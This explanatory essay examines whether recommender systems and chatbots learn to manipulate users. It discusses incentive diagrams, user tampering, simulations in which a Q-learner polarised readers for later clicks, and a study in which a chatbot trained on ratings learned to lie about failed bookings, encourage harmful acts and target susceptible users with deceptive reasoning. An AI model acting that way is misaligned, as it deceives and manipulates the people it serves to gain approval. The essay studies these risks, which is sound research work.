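Nobody knows these click rates in advance for a real recommender, but it may still be possible to say which things can affect which others. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which draw a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utility (the quantity to be maximised) and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it makes that decision. Any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

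In the researchers' recommender example, the system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect his clicks both directly and by changing his opinions. The researchers suggest that a recommender might benefit from changing his opinions with posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

Their term for a route of this kind is an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has one on a variable T if it would matter to the system's reward how its decision influenced T, apart from everything else the decision does. The formal condition is that, for every optimal policy,

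E[U with T as it would be under decision d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

U is the total reward and d is some decision the system could have made. The left-hand side keeps the system's actual decision but gives T the value it would have had under d.

In the ten-round example, let the decision be whether to show X or Y throughout, and let T be whether the user acquires the taste for Y. Showing Y is best, with 4.5 clicks on average. If the system still showed Y but the user's tastes stayed as they would have been had he seen only X, each showing would have a 0.10 chance of a click, and the average total would fall to 1.0. Because the two totals differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on T.

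Over seven rounds, the best decision is X, which earns 2.8 clicks. Giving the user a taste for Y leaves that total unchanged, because the system never shows him Y. The system therefore has no incentive to change his taste, although the arrows in the diagram are the same as before.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. "Admits" means that some numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive, though the seven-round case shows that the actual numbers may not. The lack of a path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. For example, a myopic learner has no incentive to change a user's tastes next month, because no arrow leads from those tastes to the click it is rewarded for.

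The definition deliberately excludes side effects. A myopic recommender that wears down its users' trust with clickbait has no instrumental control incentive on that trust, because the trust is lost after the click. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an incentive to influence exists whenever every optimal policy changes the user compared with doing nothing. The clickbait case counts under that definition. Writers who disagree about whether myopic recommenders have an incentive to influence people may be using different definitions.

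Everitt and colleagues note that diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is. Drawing a diagram also requires already knowing the causal relationships. Incentives concern optimal policies, which a given learner may never find. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) contrasts incentives with intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

### The path through hidden preferences

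*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies these diagrams to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. Such a system typically records how the user responded to recent recommendations and treats that record as the state of the world. The record doesn't include why the user clicked, which Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate with a thought experiment. Two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

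Their diagram therefore includes a hidden variable for the interests and opinions that a person's clicks do not reveal. One path from decision to reward is the intended one: the system recommends an article, the user clicks, and the click earns a reward. Another path goes through the hidden variable:

recommendation → hidden preferences → response to a later recommendation → later reward

The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences under Everitt and colleagues' criterion. The system can act on this incentive just by learning that some sequences of recommendations get more clicks than others, without representing the preferences themselves.

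Kasirzadeh and Evans call the resulting strategy user tampering, and give two definitions that separate the opportunity from its use:

- *Learnable.* User tampering is learnable for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences at some point in time. It has such a goal when there is an instrumental control incentive on those preferences and some particular change in them would raise its expected reward.
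- *Exploits.* A recommender exploits user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its learned policy recommends something different from what the same learning process would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

Tampering is learnable in the ten-round example. If recommendations could not affect tastes, Y would always have a 0.10 chance and any competent learner would settle on X. A far-sighted learner that discovers the gain from changing tastes shows Y instead, so it exploits user tampering. A learner that explores too little to discover this gain shows X whether or not recommendations affect tastes, so it does not exploit tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for exploitation in a simulation of a recommender trained by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Meeting their definition does not establish whether a system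 changes its users on purpose.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish user tampering from an older worry about reinforcement learning, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. A recommender would do this if it altered the click counter to record two clicks for every real one. Changing the user affects which recommendations earn a reward, but it leaves the reward function unchanged, because that function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the user's clicks are real. The user is part of the environment, and his preferences help determine what state follows each recommendation. In reinforcement learning, the rule that gives the probability of each next state is called the transition function, so Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as tampering with transitions.

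Several remedies for reward tampering do not carry over to recommenders because they assume that the hidden quantity, here the user's preferences, has no effect on the next state. A recommender's next state includes the user's latest clicks, which depend on those preferences, and the system could not learn which recommendations work without the clicks. Another remedy, scoring recommendations with an explicit model of what the user likes, does carry over in principle.

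### Scoring by the user's earlier tastes

Everitt and colleagues propose, as described earlier, rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the diagram, this removes the path through the user's opinions. The recommender still has an incentive to choose posts with high predicted clicks, so it still delivers posts the user wants.

Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own. This only partly answers the earlier objection that past clicks already reflect influence that acts quickly on users, because it excludes the influence of other posts but not the immediate effect of the post itself.

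In the ten-round example, a model of the user's original tastes gives Y a 0.10 chance of a click in every round. Always showing Y would score 1.0 and always showing X would score 4.0, so the recommender shows X. But if the user takes up chess at a club, the model still scores chess videos at 0.10, and he still sees few of them. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a similar case in which someone becomes interested in politics on his own.

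Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in. Periodically retraining the model may not solve it, because if the system has kept a user's preferences from changing, measuring them again will give the same result.

Scoring by earlier preferences can also change a person in ways he comes to dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant encourages him to write, but living as a poet makes him averse to it. The assistant still follows his original ambition, so it keeps pushing him to write even though he is now unhappy.

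### Ignoring one route to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. For a proposed action a, the designer picks a default action ā and calculates

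value of a = expected reward if the system does a, but the delicate part develops as it would have under ā

They illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates the short way's value as if the person were still standing there, gets zero, and takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent does take the short way.

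Similarly, a recommender with this objective would show Y to anyone who already had a taste for it, including the 1.2 per cent of users to whom random exploration had shown it three times. It would not show Y in order to create that taste.

The designer can set the default by simulating how preferences would develop under a policy he trusts, assuming some rule for how they develop by themselves, or holding them fixed at their current values. The table uses current values and a model of original tastes that is assumed never to be updated.

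| What earns the reward over ten rounds | User new to Y | User who came to like Y elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All clicks | Y | Y |
| Only the immediate click | X | Y |
| Clicks predicted from original tastes | X | X |
| All clicks, with tastes held at current values | X | Y |

The path-specific objective in the last row makes the same choices here as a myopic learner, but their choices would differ when other long-term effects matter. If good recommendations make a user more likely to come back, the path-specific objective can count those later visits. Farquhar and colleagues treat such loyalty as a legitimate aim, and acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a moral choice.

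Experiments cannot in general measure path-specific effects that extend over more than one step. A researcher would have to show a user one feed and observe how he responds with the tastes that a different feed would have given him. A simulator can calculate this response, but only as accurately as it represents people.

Even a perfect path-specific objective would not eliminate side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulation devised by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. By assumption, users become more interested in whatever topics they see. All three defaults slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Random recommendations also caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

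The method therefore makes a recommender safe only if undirected influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be roughly true of political beliefs, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. They offer no proof, and they describe a case where this assumption would fail. The content that most interests someone, given his present views, might also radicalise him, in which case a system would radicalise him even though it had no incentive to.

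### When people change for good reasons

All of these remedies need some account of how a person's preferences ought to develop. In an earlier paper, Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed "natural preference shifts" as a standard. Ideally, these would be the changes a person would go through with access to all content and the ability to process it. Since no such person exists, they instead used the changes that a random feed would cause. They then trained a simulated recommender to raise engagement as judged by the user's current preferences, his initial ones, and those a random feed would have given him.

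In a simulation built so that shifting users' preferences would raise engagement, the penalty lowered the recommender's engagement score from 7.49 to 5.28 when measured by users' current preferences, but raised it from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured by their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty may also apply to harmless changes. A random feed is a poor guide to how anyone would ideally develop, and this standard does not count it as a benefit when someone discovers chess only through good recommendations.

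In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including scoring by initial, current, final and natural preferences. They found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious objectives accepts a policy only if the user would not rate it below doing nothing under any preferences they might come to have. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing passes, because the man wants opposite things before and after his conversion.

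Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the causal remedies ignore what the user thinks of the change. Some people welcome it. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences: a man may enjoy a film and wish he did not, or dislike exercise and wish he liked it. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. People also have preferences about how they change, and may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about something but not by being worked on. (The same person could want to like chess and not want a feed to make him like it.)

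This gives a way to distinguish drawing a user into chess from drawing them into extremism, which click counts do not. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user should ask the user first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that they could correct them. Asking first requires the system to predict such changes, which is the same problem Carroll and colleagues were trying to solve with their model of users.

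Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change even that. They admit that a recommender could try to alter users' meta-preferences and so get their approval for everything else. They also admit that nobody knows how easy this would be. In the diagrams, if the system is allowed to show extremist videos only to people who want to become interested in them, that wish lies on a path from the system's recommendations to users' later clicks.

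## Whether learning systems find that strategy in experiments

An objective can favour changing users even if no learner discovers this. The fourth premise of Russell's argument is that a learner can detect the gain from changing users and attribute it to the recommendations that caused it. Researchers have tested this premise on simulated users, whose tastes they can look up rather than guess.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, separate three things that people often mean by "the system has an incentive":

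- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If some kinds of reader are harder to predict than others, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive them away, because its score would rise if they left. A myopic algorithm doesn't account for how its choices affect the audience, so this incentive doesn't affect what it learns. A slower process that compares whole recommenders does account for those effects. Even then, the recommender might not drive anyone away, because it may be too hard to learn which articles do so, or because better predictions raise the score more.

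The "auto-induced distributional shift" in the title is a change that a learning system's outputs cause in its own input data. This can be good, as when a working collision alarm leads drivers to avoid the crashes it predicted.

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the incentive is hidden from it, or because it had too little data or bad luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program.

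### Two tests of whether a learner looks ahead

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in every round and loses points according to the square of its error. Both numbers average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. This lowers total error over time if that variance is greater than 0.25. A learner fails the test if it makes the worse forecast to make the next round easier.

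The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

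Defecting raises a learner's reward by 1/2 in the present round and lowers it by 1 in the next, so cooperation is better for any discount factor above 1/2. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a myopic learner should defect. Cooperating counts as failing the test because it means giving up reward now to put the environment into a better state, as a recommender would if it gave up a click today to create a taste in a user.

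Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at a set interval, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The measure of success stayed the same, but large populations now often failed. Failures were more common in larger populations because these were more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperated. They were also more common when the interval was shorter, because the loop had more chances to copy that learner.

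One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. It evaluates a learner on the final round of an interval, and a learner that has cooperated throughout the interval enters that round in a better state. But some populations failed even when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest a second mechanism that doesn't require looking ahead. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its present reward tends to be higher. Steady cooperators score 0 and steady defectors score −1/2, so a loop that copies high-scoring learners will tend to copy the cooperators.

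They tested each explanation separately. An outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round, as the first explanation predicts. To isolate the second, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. Such a learner estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. In practice, the previous move is usually the same as the present one, which shifts the averages towards −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

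The failure was less common than that figure suggests. It occurred in 10 of the full set of 30 runs, and only because Krueger and colleagues had started the learner in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of defecting and losing. Without this start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour. The failure could also last, as some learners were still cooperating in runs of 50,000 rounds.

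The same thing could happen with items X and Y from the earlier example. A user new to Y clicks on it 10 per cent of the time for three rounds and 60 per cent afterwards, while X always gets 40 per cent. A recommender that had shown everybody Y for ten rounds would record an average click rate of 45 per cent for it. If the recommender kept only one average per item and ignored how often each user had seen Y, it would rate Y above X and keep showing Y. It would continue a strategy that changes users' tastes even though it gave no weight to future clicks, but it would not have found that strategy if it had started with X.

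### Taking away the reward for patience

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping. They ran several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moved every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner takes its place. Cooperation no longer raises its own score relative to the others, so the outer loop has no basis for favouring it. The equivalent for a recommender would be to rotate several models among separate groups of users, so that the model that created a taste would not receive the later clicks.

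In both unit tests, swapping brought the undesired behaviour down to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. None of the Q-learners cooperated most of the time after Krueger and colleagues introduced swapping.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next built a crude simulation of a news site, which Farquhar and colleagues later used. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. The user's interest in the type of article at the top always rises afterward. That type of user also becomes more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

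The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In one condition, Krueger and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way. In the other, they used population-based training, which compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate. They ran each condition 20 times with matching random seeds.

The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

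Greater accuracy alone might make a recommender change its users more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop had shifted their users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong performers could respond to the incentive. The results held as long as the types of user were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

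This simulation comes close to Russell's original claim, because the recommenders succeed by predicting users correctly. But some of the gain in accuracy could come from unpredictable users leaving, which would make the average user more predictable even if nobody's tastes had changed. A study of a real platform would have to follow the same users over time to distinguish changes in taste from departures.

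Context swapping did not help here. It had no significant effect on how far or how fast users shifted when combined with the outer loop, and it mainly slowed learning without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this environment because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendations change each time a recommender moves between them. Groups of real users would presumably diverge too.

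### Polarising readers for later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans thought the learners in these experiments were too different from the reinforcement learning systems in the recommender literature. Their simulation tests directly for user tampering, in which a recommender raises later engagement by changing the user's preferences or opinions. The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users differ in how likely they are to click on articles from each type of source.

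| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that is greater than 1 on average, until the chance reaches a maximum of 0.75. The same happens to right-wing users who see left-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more partisan. The recommender receives only the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number the user clicked on, and it has to infer from these counts what kind of user it is serving.

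After training by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, the recommender treated left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles, and the users' responses revealed their leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped.

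A rough calculation shows why the detour increases total clicks and why it comes early. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.30 expected clicks, because his chance of clicking is 0.10 instead of 0.40 for a left-wing article. Suppose it also raises his chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44. The recommender then makes up the loss after eight more left-wing recommendations, so the detour is worthwhile with 20 recommendations left but not with five.

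The recommender did not do this to centrists, whose tastes do not change under the polarisation rule, and mostly showed them what they already liked. This makes centrists a useful control, since the same policy did polarise the users whose polarisation increased its reward. The policy also worked on four kinds of user that were not in the training population, including an extreme left-wing user with a 0.50 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 0.05 chance of clicking on anything else.

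Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude alternative, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The crude policy earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because training converged on tampering every time they repeated it, even though a policy that was not designed to polarise anyone did nearly as well. The result also suggests that tampering gained little here, and a gain that small might disappear in noisier data. The comparison is imperfect because a third of the random recommendations come from the opposing source, so the crude policy also polarises users somewhat by accident.

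The choice of algorithm also limits how far the result supports premise 4. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy, because deep Q-learning, which large systems would need, might have settled on a safe policy and missed a better one. The experiment therefore shows that tampering was the best policy in this environment and that a learner with a convergence guarantee could find it, but not that a larger system without the guarantee would. Kasirzadeh and Evans call for a replication with deep Q-learning.

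### The same learner with and without foresight

In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues trained the same deep reinforcement learning algorithm twice on the same simulated users, once with a discount factor of 0 and once with 0.99. The difference between the results therefore comes from how much later engagement counted.

The simulation represents each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle. The closer the two directions, the more the item engages the user. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Their choices are partly random, but less so when their tastes are around 80 degrees and least so around 270. Users with tastes in those regions more reliably pick items that suit them, so they engage more. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation this way to give the recommender an incentive to make users more predictable.

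The rule for how tastes change comes from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users move towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to look like the present one. So a feed full of one kind of item shifts their tastes towards that kind.

The far-sighted recommender moved users' tastes well away from where they started and gathered them in one region of the circle. The myopic recommender, which gives no weight to later engagement, moved them the same way but much less. With a random feed, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other region. Some of the change therefore occurs without foresight, and foresight adds to it.

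To judge such changes, Carroll and colleagues add up engagement as judged by users' current tastes, their initial ones, and those a random feed would have given them. They treat no change at all and the change under a random feed as "safe shifts", which a designer trusts not to be especially harmful. (The totals in the table differ slightly from the sums of the rows because of rounding.)

| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic | Far-sighted | Far-sighted, with a penalty for unsafe shifts |
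|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| As a random feed would have left them | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

By the total, the far-sighted recommender is 35 per cent worse than the myopic one, which is 40 per cent worse than the recommender with the penalty. These percentages depend on weighting the three rows equally and accepting a random feed as a standard, so they do not measure harm to users. The far-sighted recommender beats the myopic one by 31 per cent on current tastes alone, the row closest to what a platform can observe. A company that compared the two on engagement would therefore keep the far-sighted one, which changes people more.

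Another experiment by Carroll and colleagues bears more directly on whether a real system could find the strategy. A company would probably not let an untrained recommender experiment on its customers, so they fitted a model of the users to logs of earlier sessions and trained a far-sighted recommender against that model. On the original simulated users, this recommender scored 6.40 on current tastes and −1.24 on initial ones. It still shifted users' tastes and got more engagement than the myopic recommender, though less than one trained directly on the simulated users. The logs contained enough information about how feeds change tastes for the recommender to learn to shift them.

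However, those logs were unusually informative. In half of the sessions, the earlier system had chosen at random among feeds that mostly contained one kind of item, which made the effect of each kind easy to see. The fitted model also started with the correct formula for how users choose an item given their tastes. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues gave their recommenders running estimates of each user's preferences, which a deployed system would have to infer.

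### What the experimenters put in

In all three simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which recommendations change users. Krueger and colleagues made interest rise with every exposure. Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing articles polarise people. Carroll and colleagues made users easier to satisfy in certain regions and had the feed move them there. The experiments therefore cannot be evidence for the second and third premises of Russell's argument, that some user states yield more responses and that recommendations can move people into those states, because the researchers built both premises into their simulations.

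All three teams acknowledge this in some form. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the users to shift, and that their finding is how much the outer loop adds. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that. But the researchers did not program the recommenders' behaviour, such as the Q-learner showing right-wing articles to left-wing users for a quarter of the session.

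The simulations also make detection easier than it would be on a real platform. A single article from the opposing side immediately changes a user's click rate, and the simulated users click on 5 to 75 per cent of what they see, far more than users do on most real platforms. Real people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the feed, which would add noise. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest adding such outside changes to future simulations, along with more sources and longer sessions.

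Newer simulators rely less on hand-written rules. *Mirroring Users* (2025) describes a simulator fine-tuned on user feedback. Adding its simulated responses to a recommender's training data made the recommender more accurate. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), recommendation policies interact with a learned model of users for ten turns and are compared by total engagement. For users who strongly liked a category, the researchers also changed past five-star ratings in that category to one star, and the simulated engagement changed in response.

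A learner could exploit that sensitivity by steering a simulated user's history towards whatever the model associates with high engagement. That would not show that the learner could change a real person. People with different histories may have had different tastes all along, and a model fitted to logs can fail to separate those tastes from ones that the recommendations caused. The paper describes the simulator as a useful stand-in for reward and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

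Other simulators use language models to play the members of a social network. *PolicySim* (2026) trains such agents and then uses a bandit algorithm to learn which platform interventions best serve an objective chosen in advance. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) is about how different recommendation strategies affect the agents' opinions. Researchers could train myopic and far-sighted recommenders on the same simulated network and compare how the agents' views change. This could be a harder test of premise 4 because nobody would have written an equation for the recommenders' influence, but the result would still depend on whether the agents respond to a feed as people do.

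### Chatbots trained on approval

A related experiment has already used language models as simulated users, with a chatbot in place of the recommender. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had been through safety training. The simulated users rated its replies, and training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. This cycle repeated until the ratings stopped improving.

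Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket but cannot see that the booking tool has failed. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users say they want to take drugs or commit violence and reward encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

Encouraging somebody who already wants encouragement exploits a preference without changing it. In a third setting, which is closer to Russell's claim, the user is undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. If he goes ahead, he enjoys it and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. It was earning later approval by influencing what the user did. Williams and colleagues admit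 that this setup is unrealistic.

The researchers also tested what happens when few users are open to such influence. In the conversations about drugs and violence, they made only 2 per cent of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from the background information it had about them, and behaved properly with everyone else. A system can therefore learn to exploit an effect that is tiny when averaged over a whole population, provided it can tell which users are susceptible. A recommender would have to identify them from viewing histories, which may be a weaker clue than a written description of someone's character.

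Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change. Attempts to prevent the change had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the prompts that made some of them reward bad advice, but they left the chatbot to find its own way of getting good ratings. The route to approval was therefore artificial, though less explicit than in the recommender simulations. The researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people would give such feedback, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which chatbots trained on ratings misled human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

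The experiment provides little evidence about patient strategies. The main conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over up to ten turns did not significantly increase the harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to myopic if each reply counts as a separate action.

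Unlike a Q-learner, a chatbot can write out its reasoning before it replies. Williams and colleagues examined this reasoning in a model trained with 10 per cent of users open to manipulation. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often included plans to deceive the user for that purpose. This would be evidence that the model intended to manipulate people if the reasoning reflected how it arrived at its replies. Earlier research had found that such reasoning may not, and Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent.

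## The difference between optimisation pressure and purpose

The learners in these experiments adopted strategies that changed simulated users. This leaves open whether training favoured each strategy because it changed users (premise 5) and whether changing users was then a goal of the system (premise 6). Optimisation pressure is the tendency of training or selection to favour whatever raises the objective, whether or not anything represents that objective. A purpose, as the term is used here, is an outcome that a system acts to produce, so the system would act differently if its action no longer produced that outcome. A recommender can change its users a great deal without having a purpose.

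### Narrowing that nothing aims at

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user who sees five items at each step from a catalogue of 100. The user's interest in an item is a number μ, and he clicks on the item with probability 1 / (1 + e^−μ), so an interest of 0 gives an even chance. Clicking on an item changes his interest in it by a small amount δ, and ignoring it changes his interest by −δ. For about half the items δ is positive, so a click makes him more likely to click on the same item again.

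Five recommenders each ran for 5,000 steps. The "Oracle" has exact data on the user's present interests and shows the five items that interest him most. The "Optimal Oracle" shows the five items with the largest δ, regardless of his present interests. These items change his interests fastest and get the most clicks in the long run. Two bandit algorithms learn from clicks, and the fifth recommender picks items at random. Under every recommender except the random one, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. The Optimal Oracle moved his interests furthest, followed by the Oracle and then the bandits. Random recommendations also moved them, but slowly.

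The Oracle and the Optimal Oracle left the user with similarly narrow interests, although only the Optimal Oracle chose items to change him. Persistent drift is also not a sign that a system aims to cause it. Adding new items fast enough stopped the drift under both bandits and under random choice, but not under either oracle.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that a user's interest in an item will almost certainly move arbitrarily far from where it began if two conditions hold. The system must keep showing the item forever, and there must be some level of interest above which the user's interest can always rise further and below which it can always fall further. The second condition describes the user, and neither depends on the recommender's objective, which affects only how fast the user's interest changes.

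A platform's click log could show users' behaviour narrowing even when their tastes had not changed. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose preferences never change. It measured the overlap between two similar users' choices (the number of items both had consumed divided by the number either had consumed) and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes. Recommenders trained only once produced a small extra overlap that faded. With retraining at every step on all earlier data, the extra overlap kept growing for every recommender except a random one, and users got no more of what they valued. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, re-implements the experiment, including the comparison between single and repeated training.

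### Four systems and one narrowed user

Four hypothetical video apps each have a user who now cares about little except football. On all four, people with narrow tastes have so far clicked more than other people.

- *Feedback loop.* A myopic model shows the clip that the user is most likely to click on next, and engineers retrain it every night. Football clips make him keener on football, so the model shows him more of them.
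- *Selected policy.* Engineers write a hundred fixed ranking rules, try each on a separate group of users for a year, and keep the one with the most clicks. The winner simply repeats whatever topic the user last clicked on. It won because repetition narrows tastes.
- *Value learner.* A reinforcement learner stores an estimate of the total future clicks that each recommendation will bring in each situation. Its estimates for football clips rose because more clicks followed them. Nothing in it records why those clicks came.
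- *Planner.* The system has a model of how clips change tastes and how tastes affect clicks. It works through possible sequences of recommendations, finds one in which a narrowed user clicks more, and starts on it.

Suppose that people with narrow tastes no longer click more than others in the long run, but each clip is still as likely to get an immediate click.

The feedback loop continues as before because it never counted the later clicks. The selected policy also continues, since its rule is to repeat topics regardless of clicks. The policy will stay in the app until the company runs another test.

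The value learner stops preferring the unfamiliar item only some time after the later clicks disappear. In an earlier example with invented numbers, a far-sighted learner valued an unfamiliar item at 1.16 and a familiar one at 1.00. Without the later clicks, the unfamiliar item was worth 0.98. If each new trial moves the learner's estimate a tenth of the way towards that new value, the estimate after n trials is 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 1.00 on the 21st trial. A real learner would take longer, because it would first have to relearn what the later state is worth. If its engineers had stopped training it, its preference would never change.

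Once someone corrects its model, the planner can stop without showing another clip. If football clips no longer narrowed tastes but motor-racing clips did, a planner whose model covered both could also switch to racing clips at once, whereas the value learner would have to find them by trial and error.

| System | What connects narrowing with clicks | If narrowing stopped paying |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Nothing: only the next click counts | No change |
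| Selected policy | The result of a past test | No change until the next test |
| Value learner | Estimates built up from past clicks | Stops after enough new trials |
| Planner | A model of the user | Stops once the model is corrected |

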